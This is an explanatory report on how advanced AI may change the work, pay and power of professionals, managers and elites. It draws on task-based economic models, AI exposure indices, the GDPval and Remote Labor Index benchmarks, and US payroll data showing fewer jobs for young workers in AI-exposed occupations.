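# How advanced AI could affect professionals, managers, scientists and the powerful

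## Who professionals and elites are, and where their advantage comes from

Professionals earn their living from expert judgement in fields that usually require a degree or a licence, such as law, medicine, engineering or science. Through most of the twentieth century, new technology tended to raise demand for their work, but advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may not. Large language models, its best-known form, write and analyse text and code, and newer systems carry out long sequences of tasks with little supervision. These systems can do a growing share of professionals' work, and a few companies own the most capable ones. AI could therefore change the standing of professionals and of the people who own, control or get early access to these systems.

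### The groups and their overlaps

Official statistics classify people by the work they do. The standard list is the International Labour Organization's *International Standard Classification of Occupations 2008*, which the World Health Organization republishes (2025). It defines professionals as people who add to the stock of knowledge, apply scientific or artistic concepts and theories, or teach them. This clearly includes scientists. Managers plan, direct, coordinate and evaluate what an organisation does, and they include chief executives, legislators and senior officials.

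An elite consists of people with unusual influence over economic or political decisions, whether through ownership, office or expertise. Elites have no occupational code because being one is not a kind of work.

One person can belong to several of these groups, and people with the same degree can want different things from AI, depending on where their income and influence come from. A salaried lawyer lives on her pay, so she wants legal judgement to stay scarce. A chief executive with a large block of shares is a manager too, but her shares may rise if the company needs fewer lawyers, even if AI also takes over parts of her own job. A senior official has authority, a fixed salary and usually no stake in any firm. He relies on experts for advice and on tax revenue, much of which comes from professional salaries. The founder of an AI company may be a scientist by training and a manager by position,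 yet gain from every professional task that the company's product takes on.

### Expertise, authority and ownership

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright spent much of his career studying professionals and managers. Marx's theory divided people into owners and workers, but the growing middle class of the twentieth century fitted neither group. According to EBSCO's *Contradictory Class Locations*, Wright placed the middle class between the two groups, with conflicting ties to both. A salaried hospital director, for instance, gives orders but can also lose the job. *An Agenda for Class Analysis* (2019) lists the three assets Wright used to distinguish these positions: property, authority and skills.

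Wright (1984) later criticised his own scheme because it moved attention from exploitation (who gains from whose work) to domination (who gives orders to whom). The distinction is useful for thinking about AI because a company could remove half its managers, which would change who gives orders, while the income still went to the same shareholders.

Expertise pays more when it is scarce. Part of a specialist's income is what it takes to keep her in the field, and economists call anything above that rent, meaning income due to scarcity or restricted entry. Long training and licences both produce rent. If a machine can give the same advice, the specialist's knowledge is still as true and useful, but it earns her less. Expertise also brings political influence because it makes people hard to replace. A government cannot run courts, hospitals or a power grid without thousands of trained people,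 and they can refuse, resign or emigrate. That threat weakens as they become easier to replace.

People have authority only while they hold the position it comes with. They can direct other people's time and an organisation's budget, and have some control over which information reaches the top. In politics, authority is the power to organise. Professionals without any authority at work can also organise, through associations and unions, and they can vote. Voting is the only form of influence here that does not depend on anyone needing their labour. But each person's vote counts equally, and professionals are a minority of the electorate in most countries, so voting helps them only when others vote the same way.

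Owners earn income from their assets without having to work for it. A lawyer's income is limited by the hours she can work, but a shareholder's is not, and the shareholder can save that income, bequeath it or borrow against it. Money also gives owners political influence, because they can donate, lobby, buy media companies or invest in another country instead. In AI, the most important assets are the trained models, the data centres that run them and shares in the companies that own both.

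### Why AI differs from earlier automation

AI may differ from earlier automation in whose work it affects. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes a study in which Huben Liu, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller compared patents from 1850 to 2024 with descriptions of the tasks in each decade's jobs. They counted a task as one that a technology could take over if its description closely matched the patent text. From the mid-nineteenth century on, manual tasks were by far the most exposed, and over the twentieth century better-paid and better-educated occupations generally gained from new technology. The researchers' model projects the reverse for the next five to ten years, with demand for white-collar jobs falling relative to blue-collar ones. This shift is not entirely new, since cognitive tasks had been growing more exposed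 since computers arrived around the middle of the twentieth century. Seegmiller describes "a 50-year trend in the making".

Computers took over mostly routine office work with fixed rules, such as payroll and filing. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2021), a brief from the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, found that AI had instead advanced most in abilities that non-routine work requires, such as deductive reasoning and ordering information. The most exposed occupations therefore included business professionals, managers, science and engineering professionals, and legal professionals, while cleaners and farm labourers were among the least exposed. The brief is often cited for the claim that AI threatens high-skilled office work, but it used data on AI's progress between 2010 and 2015 and on exposure in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT.

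Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could touch. It does not say whether the job shrinks or grows. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, show how researchers build such a score. They start from a US government database of 923 occupations and their tasks, and have seven AI models judge whether a current AI system could at least halve the time a task takes at equal quality. A plain yes gives the task a score β of 1. If the saving would need extra software, access to company data or machine vision, the task gets ½, and otherwise 0. The occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, with each task weighted by its share π of working time:

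$$\varepsilon = \sum_i \pi_i \beta_i$$

If a junior lawyer spends 40% of her time reviewing documents (exposure score 1), 30% searching the firm's internal files (score 0.5) and 30% with clients and in court (score 0), her overall exposure is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.55. This doesn't mean that 55% of her job will disappear.

In the version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to actual use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, legal occupations score 0.60 and paralegals 0.86. The best-paid fifth of US workers average 0.42 and the worst-paid fifth 0.09. Claude's users are largely office workers, so the fit could have exaggerated that gap, but the gap is similar without it, at 0.49 and 0.13. The number of highly exposed workers depends much more on how much credit the index gives to tasks that require extra software or vision. With no credit, 8.6 million Americans work in occupations that score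 above 0.5. With half credit the number is 30.1 million, and with full credit it is 45 million. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle how much credit is right. Any headline about "millions of exposed workers" therefore depends on a choice of this kind.

Observed AI use is also higher in jobs that require more education. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) matched Anthropic's usage-based exposure rates to the education that 670 US occupations require. The rates averaged 12–13% for jobs that need a bachelor's degree or more, and under 1% for jobs that need little preparation. These rates give only a partial view because they reflect use of one company's product, and they are far below the theoretical scores.

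The pattern also depends on which technology a measure covers. ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) compared seven measures with wages. Frey and Osborne's 2017 measure of computerisation had a correlation of −0.56, meaning that lower-paid jobs tended to be rated as more at risk. The measures designed around AI all had positive correlations, up to 0.54. According to the brief, none of the measures should be read as a forecast of job losses, because they leave out wages, adoption costs, regulation, and the extra demand that lower prices can create.

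A newer OECD study, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, seems to contradict all this. It finds that current AI is closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administration, and furthest from meeting those of work involving contextual judgement and responsibility. *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports a gap between AI and job requirements of 0.8 for office and administrative support and 5.8 for legal occupations, with lawyers, judges and chief executives among the best protected.

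The two measures disagree less than they seem to, because Mouchel and colleagues score individual tasks, while the OECD compares AI with everything an occupation demands, across nine domains that include social interaction and physical skill. AI can halve the time for most of a lawyer's tasks and still be unable to do the whole job, so a firm would need fewer lawyer-hours but would still need lawyers. That protection may not last. According to InvestmentNews, one further step in AI's cognitive abilities would extend exposure to computing, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences.

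Authority may be a more durable advantage than expertise. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates occupations by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries things and is rewarded for success. Chief executives score high on general exposure to AI but low on this measure, because success in the role has no precise definition and the setting is hard to simulate. The ratings have not yet been tested against what companies have automated.

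### A law firm, its client and its AI supplier

A law firm brings all of these positions together. Its junior lawyers have expertise. The partners have scarcer expertise, authority over the juniors and a share of the firm. The client has money and a choice of firms, and the AI supplier owns the model.

An invented example shows what each could gain or lose. A client is buying a company and needs its contracts reviewed. The work takes 1,000 hours of junior time at 400 dollars an hour, so the bill is 400,000 dollars. Half pays the juniors and, leaving other costs aside, the partners keep the rest. Now an AI system halves the hours. If the firm bills by the hour, its bill halves too, so the partners have good reason to dislike the system. If the firm instead charges a fixed price per review, the work needs 100,000 dollars less in junior pay, and who ends up with that money depends on who has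 alternatives.

| Thousand dollars | Before AI | One AI supplier | Competing suppliers and firms | One AI supplier, more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients pay | 400 | 400 | 305 | 640 |
| Junior lawyers receive | 200 | 100 | 100 | 220 |
| Partners receive | 200 | 210 | 200 | 330 |
| AI supplier receives | 0 | 90 | 5 | 90 |

A supplier without rivals can charge 90,000 dollars and leave the partners just enough to make the purchase worthwhile. If running the model costs 5,000, the other 85,000 is rent. If several suppliers offer equally good systems, the price falls towards the running cost, and if law firms compete as well, the client gets the saving. In both cases the juniors lose half their paid hours, because AI substitutes for their labour and so lowers demand for it.

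The last column assumes that faster reviews bring in new clients, whose other legal business takes 600 hours of junior time at the usual rate. The juniors now work 1,100 hours, more than before, so AI has become a complement to their labour, meaning that it raises demand for their work. Whether enough new work turns up is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between junior lawyers and radiologists.

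The table also shows that a falling labour share doesn't prove that anyone's wages have dropped. Labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work rather than from owning capital. If we treat the firm as a small economy and the partners' income as profit (in reality it is a mix of profit and pay), the labour share is the juniors' share of the total. It falls from 50% to 34% in the last column, although their pay rises by a tenth.

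Law firms draw their partners from their juniors, so a firm that hires half as many juniors saves money now but may run short of experienced lawyers in ten years. Those it does not hire look for work elsewhere. According to the ILO brief, displacement among paralegals and accountants is expected to put pressure on related jobs such as auditing and compliance. Partners could lose work too, because a client may buy the AI system directly and send the firm only what legally requires a lawyer's signature, and the system's supplier may start to sell legal services itself.

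### Two separate questions

AI can weaken professionals without strengthening those who control it, even inside this one firm. When AI suppliers compete, the juniors lose half their income, the AI companies barely cover their costs, and the client gains. If open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, became as useful as the ones that companies keep to themselves, expertise could become cheap across whole professions without making any AI company rich.

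In the last column the juniors and partners all earn more than before, and the supplier still collects 85,000 dollars of rent on every review. If thousands of firms buy from the same supplier and cannot easily switch, it has a large income and some power over the profession, since it can raise its price or cut a customer off. Control of AI could also bring power with little effect on professional pay, for example if a government had a system for cyber operations that its rivals lacked.

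AI could also affect members of the same profession differently. With a single supplier and no new work, junior lawyers' income halves, while the partners gain 10,000 dollars.

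## When AI replaces expert work and when it makes it more valuable

In the law-firm example, the same AI system either halved the junior lawyers' income or raised it by a tenth, depending on how much new work came in. Economists study such cases by treating a job as a set of tasks, some of which a machine can take over. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known version of this approach, which they summarise in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019).

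### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In the model, an employer gives each task to the worker or the machine, whichever does it more cheaply, so the more capable one doesn't always get it. If checking an AI's draft takes a lawyer as long as writing one, she will keep writing her own.

In a simplified form, a group's total pay W equals customers' spending on the service, Y, times the share s of that spending that pays for the group's labour:

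$$W = s \times Y$$

When AI takes over tasks, s falls, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. The service also becomes cheaper, and if customers buy enough more of it, Y rises (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines raise s again (the reinstatement effect). In the law firm that found extra work, the rise in Y more than made up for the fall in s.

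Mediocre AI can be worse for workers than excellent AI. If a system does a task for 95% of what a worker costs, the worker loses the task, but the service gets only slightly cheaper and attracts few new customers. The price can fall much further if the system does the task for 5% of the cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre kind "so-so" technologies. This comparison assumes that both kinds take over the same tasks, but excellent AI would probably take over more.

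Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, automation cut US labour demand by about 0.5% a year by taking over workers' tasks, and that new tasks for workers raised it by about as much. Between 1987 and 2017, automation cut demand by 0.7% a year, while new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. These estimates cover the whole economy and end before ChatGPT was released. Nobody knows yet how many new tasks AI will create for professionals, or whether AI will end up doing those tasks too.

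How people use AI also seems to matter. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that employment trends across US occupations correlate with the use of AI to automate work, but not with its use to assist workers.

### Whether AI takes the easy part or the hard part

Counting a job's tasks doesn't show how many people can do each one. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation's effect on pay depends on whether it removes the job's easy tasks or its hard ones. Removing the easy tasks leaves work that fewer people can do, so pay rises and the job becomes harder to enter. If the hard tasks are automated instead, more people qualify and pay falls.

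A hypothetical tax adviser spends half her time filling in forms, which many people would do for $50 an hour, and half giving advice that few people can give and that is worth $250 an hour. Her average hour is worth $150. If AI fills in the forms and she finds enough clients to spend her whole week on advice, that rises to $250, but an assistant who can only fill in forms can no longer get into the job. If AI gives the advice instead, her hour is worth $50, and she competes with everyone who can fill in a form.

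Autor and Thompson tested the argument on four decades of data on US occupations, using the wording of each task's description to judge how much expertise it required. Wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where it had removed expert ones. For example, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks kept the harder problem-solving, and their pay rose as their numbers shrank. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that needed the most knowledge, and their pay fell as their numbers grew.

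So AI may be good for a profession's current members but bad for its applicants. A smaller, better-paid profession suits the people already in it but shuts out students who would have entered by doing the easy work. However, the historical evidence is mostly about software that follows explicit rules. A language model can take over easy and hard tasks in the same job at once, and in that case the argument doesn't lead to a clear prediction.

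### Bottlenecks

Tasks that AI cannot do limit how much automating the rest of a job can achieve. If AI does a fraction *a* of the hours in a job and people must still do the remainder, output per hour of human work rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). That factor is 2.5 when AI does 60% of the hours, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The last few percentage points therefore raise this output far more than the first 60, and at 100% the job needs no human hours. Demand for people in a profession could hold up for years while AI approaches that point, and then fall quickly.

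A bottleneck can also lie outside the profession. If a court can hear only 500 cases a year, law firms that prepare cases in four hours instead of ten won't get more of them heard, and the judge's time becomes the scarce resource.

Quality also creates a bottleneck. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes production in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. Suppose a legal case has ten steps and one bad step ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will handle only about 60% of cases correctly (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). A client therefore has a reason to keep a lawyer even when the AI is good at every step.

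The same arithmetic can make the remaining human step more valuable. Suppose AI does nine of a task's ten steps and a lawyer does the last. If the AI is 90% reliable on each step, it gets all nine right in only 39% of cases, and her care on the tenth is wasted in the rest. If the AI becomes perfect, the outcome always depends on her step, so a given improvement in her work is worth about 2.6 times as much. Clients will pay more for a good lawyer until AI can do the tenth step too.

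### How much more work clients would buy

For jobs that keep some human tasks, employment depends heavily on how customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose a legal case takes a lawyer 10 hours, AI does 6 of them at negligible cost, and the firm passes the whole saving on to clients. The price falls to 0.4 of its old level, so the number of cases rises by a factor of 0.4 to the power −e. Each case now needs 0.4 of the old hours. Total hours as a fraction of the old total are therefore

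$$\frac{H_1}{H_0} = 0.4 \times 0.4^{-e} = 0.4^{\,1-e}$$

For a firm that started with 100 cases and 1,000 hours, this gives:

| Price elasticity e | Cases | Total hours | Share of old hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158 | 632 | 63% |
| 1 | 250 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 395 | 1,581 | 158% |

The same technology can cut lawyers' hours by more than a third or raise them by more than half, depending on how strongly demand for legal work responds to price. The break-even point is a price elasticity of demand of 1. Total spending on legal work then stays constant, so lawyers work the same number of hours if their hourly rate is unchanged.

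This result depends on several assumptions, the strongest of which is that clients get the whole saving. If the firm or its AI supplier keeps half, the price falls only to 70% of its old level. At an elasticity of 1.5, hours drop to 68% of the old total instead of rising to 158%, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.6 for hours to hold steady. The result is the same if the firm passes on the whole saving, but its fee is only half of what a case costs the client, with the rest going to court fees and expert witnesses. Market power and other costs can therefore turn AI from a complement to expert work into a substitute for it, without any change in what the AI can do.

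The example also ignores the time lawyers spend checking the AI's work. If that takes 2 hours per case, each case needs 6 hours, and total hours become 77% of the old level at an elasticity of 0.5 and 129% at 1.5, so checking makes both the loss and the gain smaller. The formula also assumes a fixed elasticity, but demand can run out after a price cut as large as 60%. A company needs one statutory audit a year, however cheap audits become, while many people with a landlord dispute never hire a lawyer because they can't afford one. Demand for audits is therefore probably much less elastic than demand for housing lawyers.

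James Bessen's *AI and Jobs* (2018) describes how machines took over almost all the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth in the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers grew because lower prices attracted so many new buyers. Once people had plenty of cloth, further automation cut jobs.

There is little evidence on how AI affects demand for professional services. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Both companies benefit if people believe this, and the finding doesn't show that clients are buying more freelance work in total.

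### Testing AI against professionals: GDPval

The example was based on the assumption that AI could do 6 of the 10 hours of work. Researchers have tested what AI can do in practice by giving it professional assignments and having experts compare the results with human work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest such test, built by OpenAI. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, software developers and journalists. These are the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product that took an expert 7 hours on average.

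For the headline result, graders from the same occupation compared unlabelled AI and human work on 220 of the tasks, and picked the better one or declared a tie. They made nine comparisons per task for each AI model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

The grading has weaknesses. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text. The Decoder suspects that neat layout swayed the graders, which is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations.

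Scores have risen quickly since then. The latest comparison with humans seems to be in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026), which reports that GPT‑5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. OpenAI is reporting on its own product using its own test, so an independent repeat would be useful.

Newer models usually come with a score on GDPval-AA instead of GDPval. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, lists only this rating. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA on OpenAI's tasks but compares AI models with each other and turns the results into an Elo rating, as in chess. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, on a scale that sets a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 266 points means winning about 82% of comparisons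 with that DeepSeek model. The rating involves no human work, so it doesn't show how often a model would beat a professional. The next two models are within 10 points of the leader, well inside the margin of error.

### Testing AI on freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

AI looks much less capable on a second test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The test contains 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis, most of them paid jobs that freelancers on Upwork had already completed. The projects took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

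In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps by itself) gets the brief and input files for a freelance project and must deliver the finished product. Evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The RLI reports that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, far more than GDPval's graders did.

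At launch in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects, or 6 of 240. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed about 16%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports the figure first published, 16.1%, based on 218 scored projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now puts it at 15.8%, equivalent to 38 of 240. With so few projects, chance alone could move that figure by almost five percentage points either way. It is also probably out of date, because Anthropic and its rivals have since released stronger models.

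Part of the increase comes from better conditions for the agents. In the early runs, they had up to an hour and $30 per project. The newer models had up to 24 hours, professional software, and a second AI that criticised drafts until it approved them. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and the other new models had $50. The better conditions are the right ones for testing whether AI can replace a freelancer, but the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models themselves improved.

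If Fable 5 had used its whole budget every time, it would have cost about 950 dollars per accepted project, more than the average freelancer charged. Actual spending was lower because the testers set the limit so that most projects would stay below it.

### What the scores mean for hours of work

A score of 85% doesn't mean that AI does 85% of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues describe a simple way to use an unreliable AI, in which the professional lets it try, checks the result, and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. If the task takes her T hours, checking takes c hours, and the AI succeeds with probability p, she can expect to spend

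$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

hours on it. The table applies this to both tests, assuming one attempt and one hour of checking.

| Test and best result | Success rate | Hours without AI | Expected hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 2025 | 47.6% | 7 | 4.7 | −33% |
| GDPval, April 2026 | 84.9% | 7 | 2.1 | −71% |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | 2.5% | 28.9 | 29.2 | +1% |
| Remote Labor Index, mid-2026 | 15.8% | 28.9 | 25.3 | −12% |

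Using the 2025 agents on the freelance projects would have wasted the professional's time. The 2026 figure for the desk work in GDPval implies a bigger saving than the 60% in the legal example. These estimates count a failed attempt as worthless, although a professional can often repair one, and count a tie as good enough.

They also assume that an hour is enough to spot a bad result, which may be optimistic. GDPval's graders took more than an hour per comparison, even with a good human version next to them. For now, checking also needs people who know the work. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT‑5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. Someone had to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed GPT‑5.5 on 17.9% of projects, almost three times the 6.25% that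 human evaluators passed.

### Why the two tests differ so much

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the best results in February 2026, which were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The models behind the two sets of scores are much the same, so the kind of work probably explains most of the gap. GDPval mainly asks for research and writing, delivered as text or office files. The Remote Labor Index leans towards 3D models, video and audio, partly because its makers chose projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening. Such projects require AI agents to operate graphical software, which is still one of their weakest skills. In the earlier setups, the agents also lacked standard programs such as Photoshop.

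Project length seems a less likely explanation, even though the freelance projects take four times as long. Within the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on long projects than on short ones. They still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some coding work that takes a person hours.

The standards also differ. A GDPval grader picks the better of two documents, and a well-formatted one may win without being ready to send. Remote Labor Index evaluators judge whether a client would accept the freelance work, so one missing file can lead them to reject it. When the index launched, they found incomplete deliverables in 36% of failed projects and poor quality in 46%.

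GDPval is closer to the actual work of lawyers, accountants and consultants, and the Remote Labor Index is closer to that of architects and designers. A third test, APEX-Agents, which Brand and Burnham also review, suggests that GDPval may overstate AI's ability even on office work. It has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and places the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects, as on a real company drive. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, although a human expert needs only about two hours per task. But its makers revised tasks to make them harder for AI, so APEX-Agents may understate AI's ability.

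In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a more recent test of long professional workflows, the best system passes 45.9% of 122 tasks but scores 77.4%. The score appears to give credit for partly finished work. If so, agents often do most of a workflow but fail the task because of bottlenecks in the rest.

### What neither test covers

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test AI on tasks where someone has already worked out what to do. The freelancers supplied their briefs after finishing the job, and reviewers made sure that nothing was missing. In real work, a client may not know what he wants, may leave out an important fact, or may change his mind when he sees a draft. GDPval found that scores dropped when the request left out some of the context. It also excludes work that depends on conversations, confidential personal data or a company's own software, and the Remote Labor Index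 excludes jobs that involve dealing with clients, such as tutoring.

Liability is also missing from these tests, which can count an ugly slide and a missed legal deadline as one loss each. In practice, a lawyer who misses a deadline can lose her client's case and her licence. A system that matches professionals on 85% of tasks could be safer or more dangerous than they are, depending on how serious its failures are on the other 15%.

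Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even if AI scored almost perfectly, it would change jobs more than eliminate them. Professionals would spend less time producing documents and more on planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. If checking a contract takes more knowledge than drafting one, Autor and Thompson's argument implies that people who can check contracts would earn more and everyone else would find fewer openings.

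But AI may not leave the hardest tasks to people. How difficult a task is for AI often has little to do with how long people take to learn it, as the music transcription and coding examples show. An AI could apply tax law better than most tax advisers but still struggle to get a complete set of receipts from a disorganised client. The adviser would then be left with dealing with the client and collecting the receipts, which many people without her training could do.

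## What employment records show about professional jobs so far

The tests above measure what AI can do, but employers decide whether to hire fewer people because of it. US payroll records to mid-2026 show a growing shortage of jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. A federal survey shows that clerical work shrank while most of the professions it can track kept growing.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

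The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million of these workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. All were full-time employees of firms that stayed with ADP throughout. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups, or quintiles.

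Employment records show no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the sample as a whole and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. Unemployment has risen slightly less since 2022 among the most exposed workers (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.85 points), according to *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

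Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other group, and this is the study's headline number. Only about half of that gap consists of jobs that disappeared. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Among more experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%.

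This gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers quit or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms had been dismissing young staff and giving their work to AI, that rate should have risen. So young people who already had exposed jobs mostly kept them, while later graduates found fewer openings. SIEPR puts unemployment among recent US graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

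Changes in base pay have hardly differed between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. But the payroll data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so they would not show a fall in bankers' bonuses.

Using data on how people use Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the link between automation and weaker employment is strongest for young workers. Among workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation increase in automation was associated with employment growth about 10 points lower. The link weakened steadily with age. Among workers aged 41 to 49, greater use of AI to assist people was associated with employment growth about 2 points higher.

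### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. One reason is that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile gained 13 points relative to the least exposed quintile by mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, when the two groups were roughly back to their 2018–19 positions. A return to normal should have ended there, but the most exposed quintile has since lost about another 17 points.

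Something else must explain that further decline, and AI is unlikely to have started it. The models of late 2022 could do little, and few firms used them. The Federal Reserve had also been raising interest rates since March of that year. SIEPR notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024, by which time the models had improved and more firms used them. AI is a more plausible cause of the decline since then, while interest rates are less plausible because the gap kept widening after they peaked.

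Education is the most serious complication. In the main comparison, young people's employment growth is 18 points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. In a second sample, which follows firms from 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment shrinks the difference from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance.

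Whether adjusting for education gives a better estimate of AI's effect depends on why education matters. If school closures left recent graduates less prepared, the smaller, adjusted estimates are closer to AI's effect. But AI may substitute best for the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of that effect. The data cannot easily separate the two explanations, since graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed quintile. In occupations with few graduates, employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which is evidence against education explaining the whole pattern.

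Lambert and Schindler propose remote work as another explanation in *The Broken Ladder* (2026). Beginners learn from the colleagues around them, so an employer whose staff work from home has less reason to hire beginners. Many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI is good at, which makes the two causes easy to confuse. Lambert and Schindler find that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for remote work.

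Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work but got a different result, and the 18-point difference shrank only to 15 points. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and judged who was junior by role instead of age. Remote work also can't explain why young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs that must be done on site, such as bank teller or receptionist, though it could be part of the explanation for other jobs.

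The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so it may not reflect the US economy as a whole. In the American Community Survey, a large census survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The gaps in the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ for education, health care and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The finding is therefore more secure for law firms, banks and software companies than for the whole economy.

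### Clerical work shrank and most professions grew

Gad Levanon, a labour economist, used a different source, the federal Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, which covers about 1.1 million workplaces and takes occupations from employers' records. He compared 2015–19 with 2023–25, leaving out the pandemic years.

An occupation can shrink just because the industries that employ it are shrinking, so Levanon separates the two. Suppose the number of bookkeepers in retail falls by 6% in a year when retail jobs in general fall by 4%. Roughly 4 points of that decline belong to retail and 2 to bookkeeping. His regression does this for every occupation *o* in every industry *i* at once:

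$$\Delta \ln E_{oi} = \alpha_o + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{oi}$$

Here E is the number of people employed, γ is the growth common to everyone in an industry, α is the growth specific to an occupation, and ε is whatever is left over. Levanon sets α to zero for the average job, so the figures in the table are growth relative to the average job, in percent a year, not changes in headcount.

| Occupation | 2015–19 | 2023–25 |
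|---|---|---|
| Operations managers | +4.7 | +5.5 |
| Life scientists | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| Engineers | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Human resources specialists | +6.6 | +1.6 |
| Art and design workers | +2.8 | −2.7 |
| Customer service representatives | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 |

"Operations managers" is short for a federal category that includes managers of finance, computing and human resources. The 2.9 million customer service representatives are also counted among the information and record clerks in the last row. Clerical work has been declining for decades, but several of these occupations were still growing before the pandemic. Changes in their industries explain little of the decline, since adjusting for industry only moves the figure for clerical work as a whole from −5.0% a year to −4.8%.

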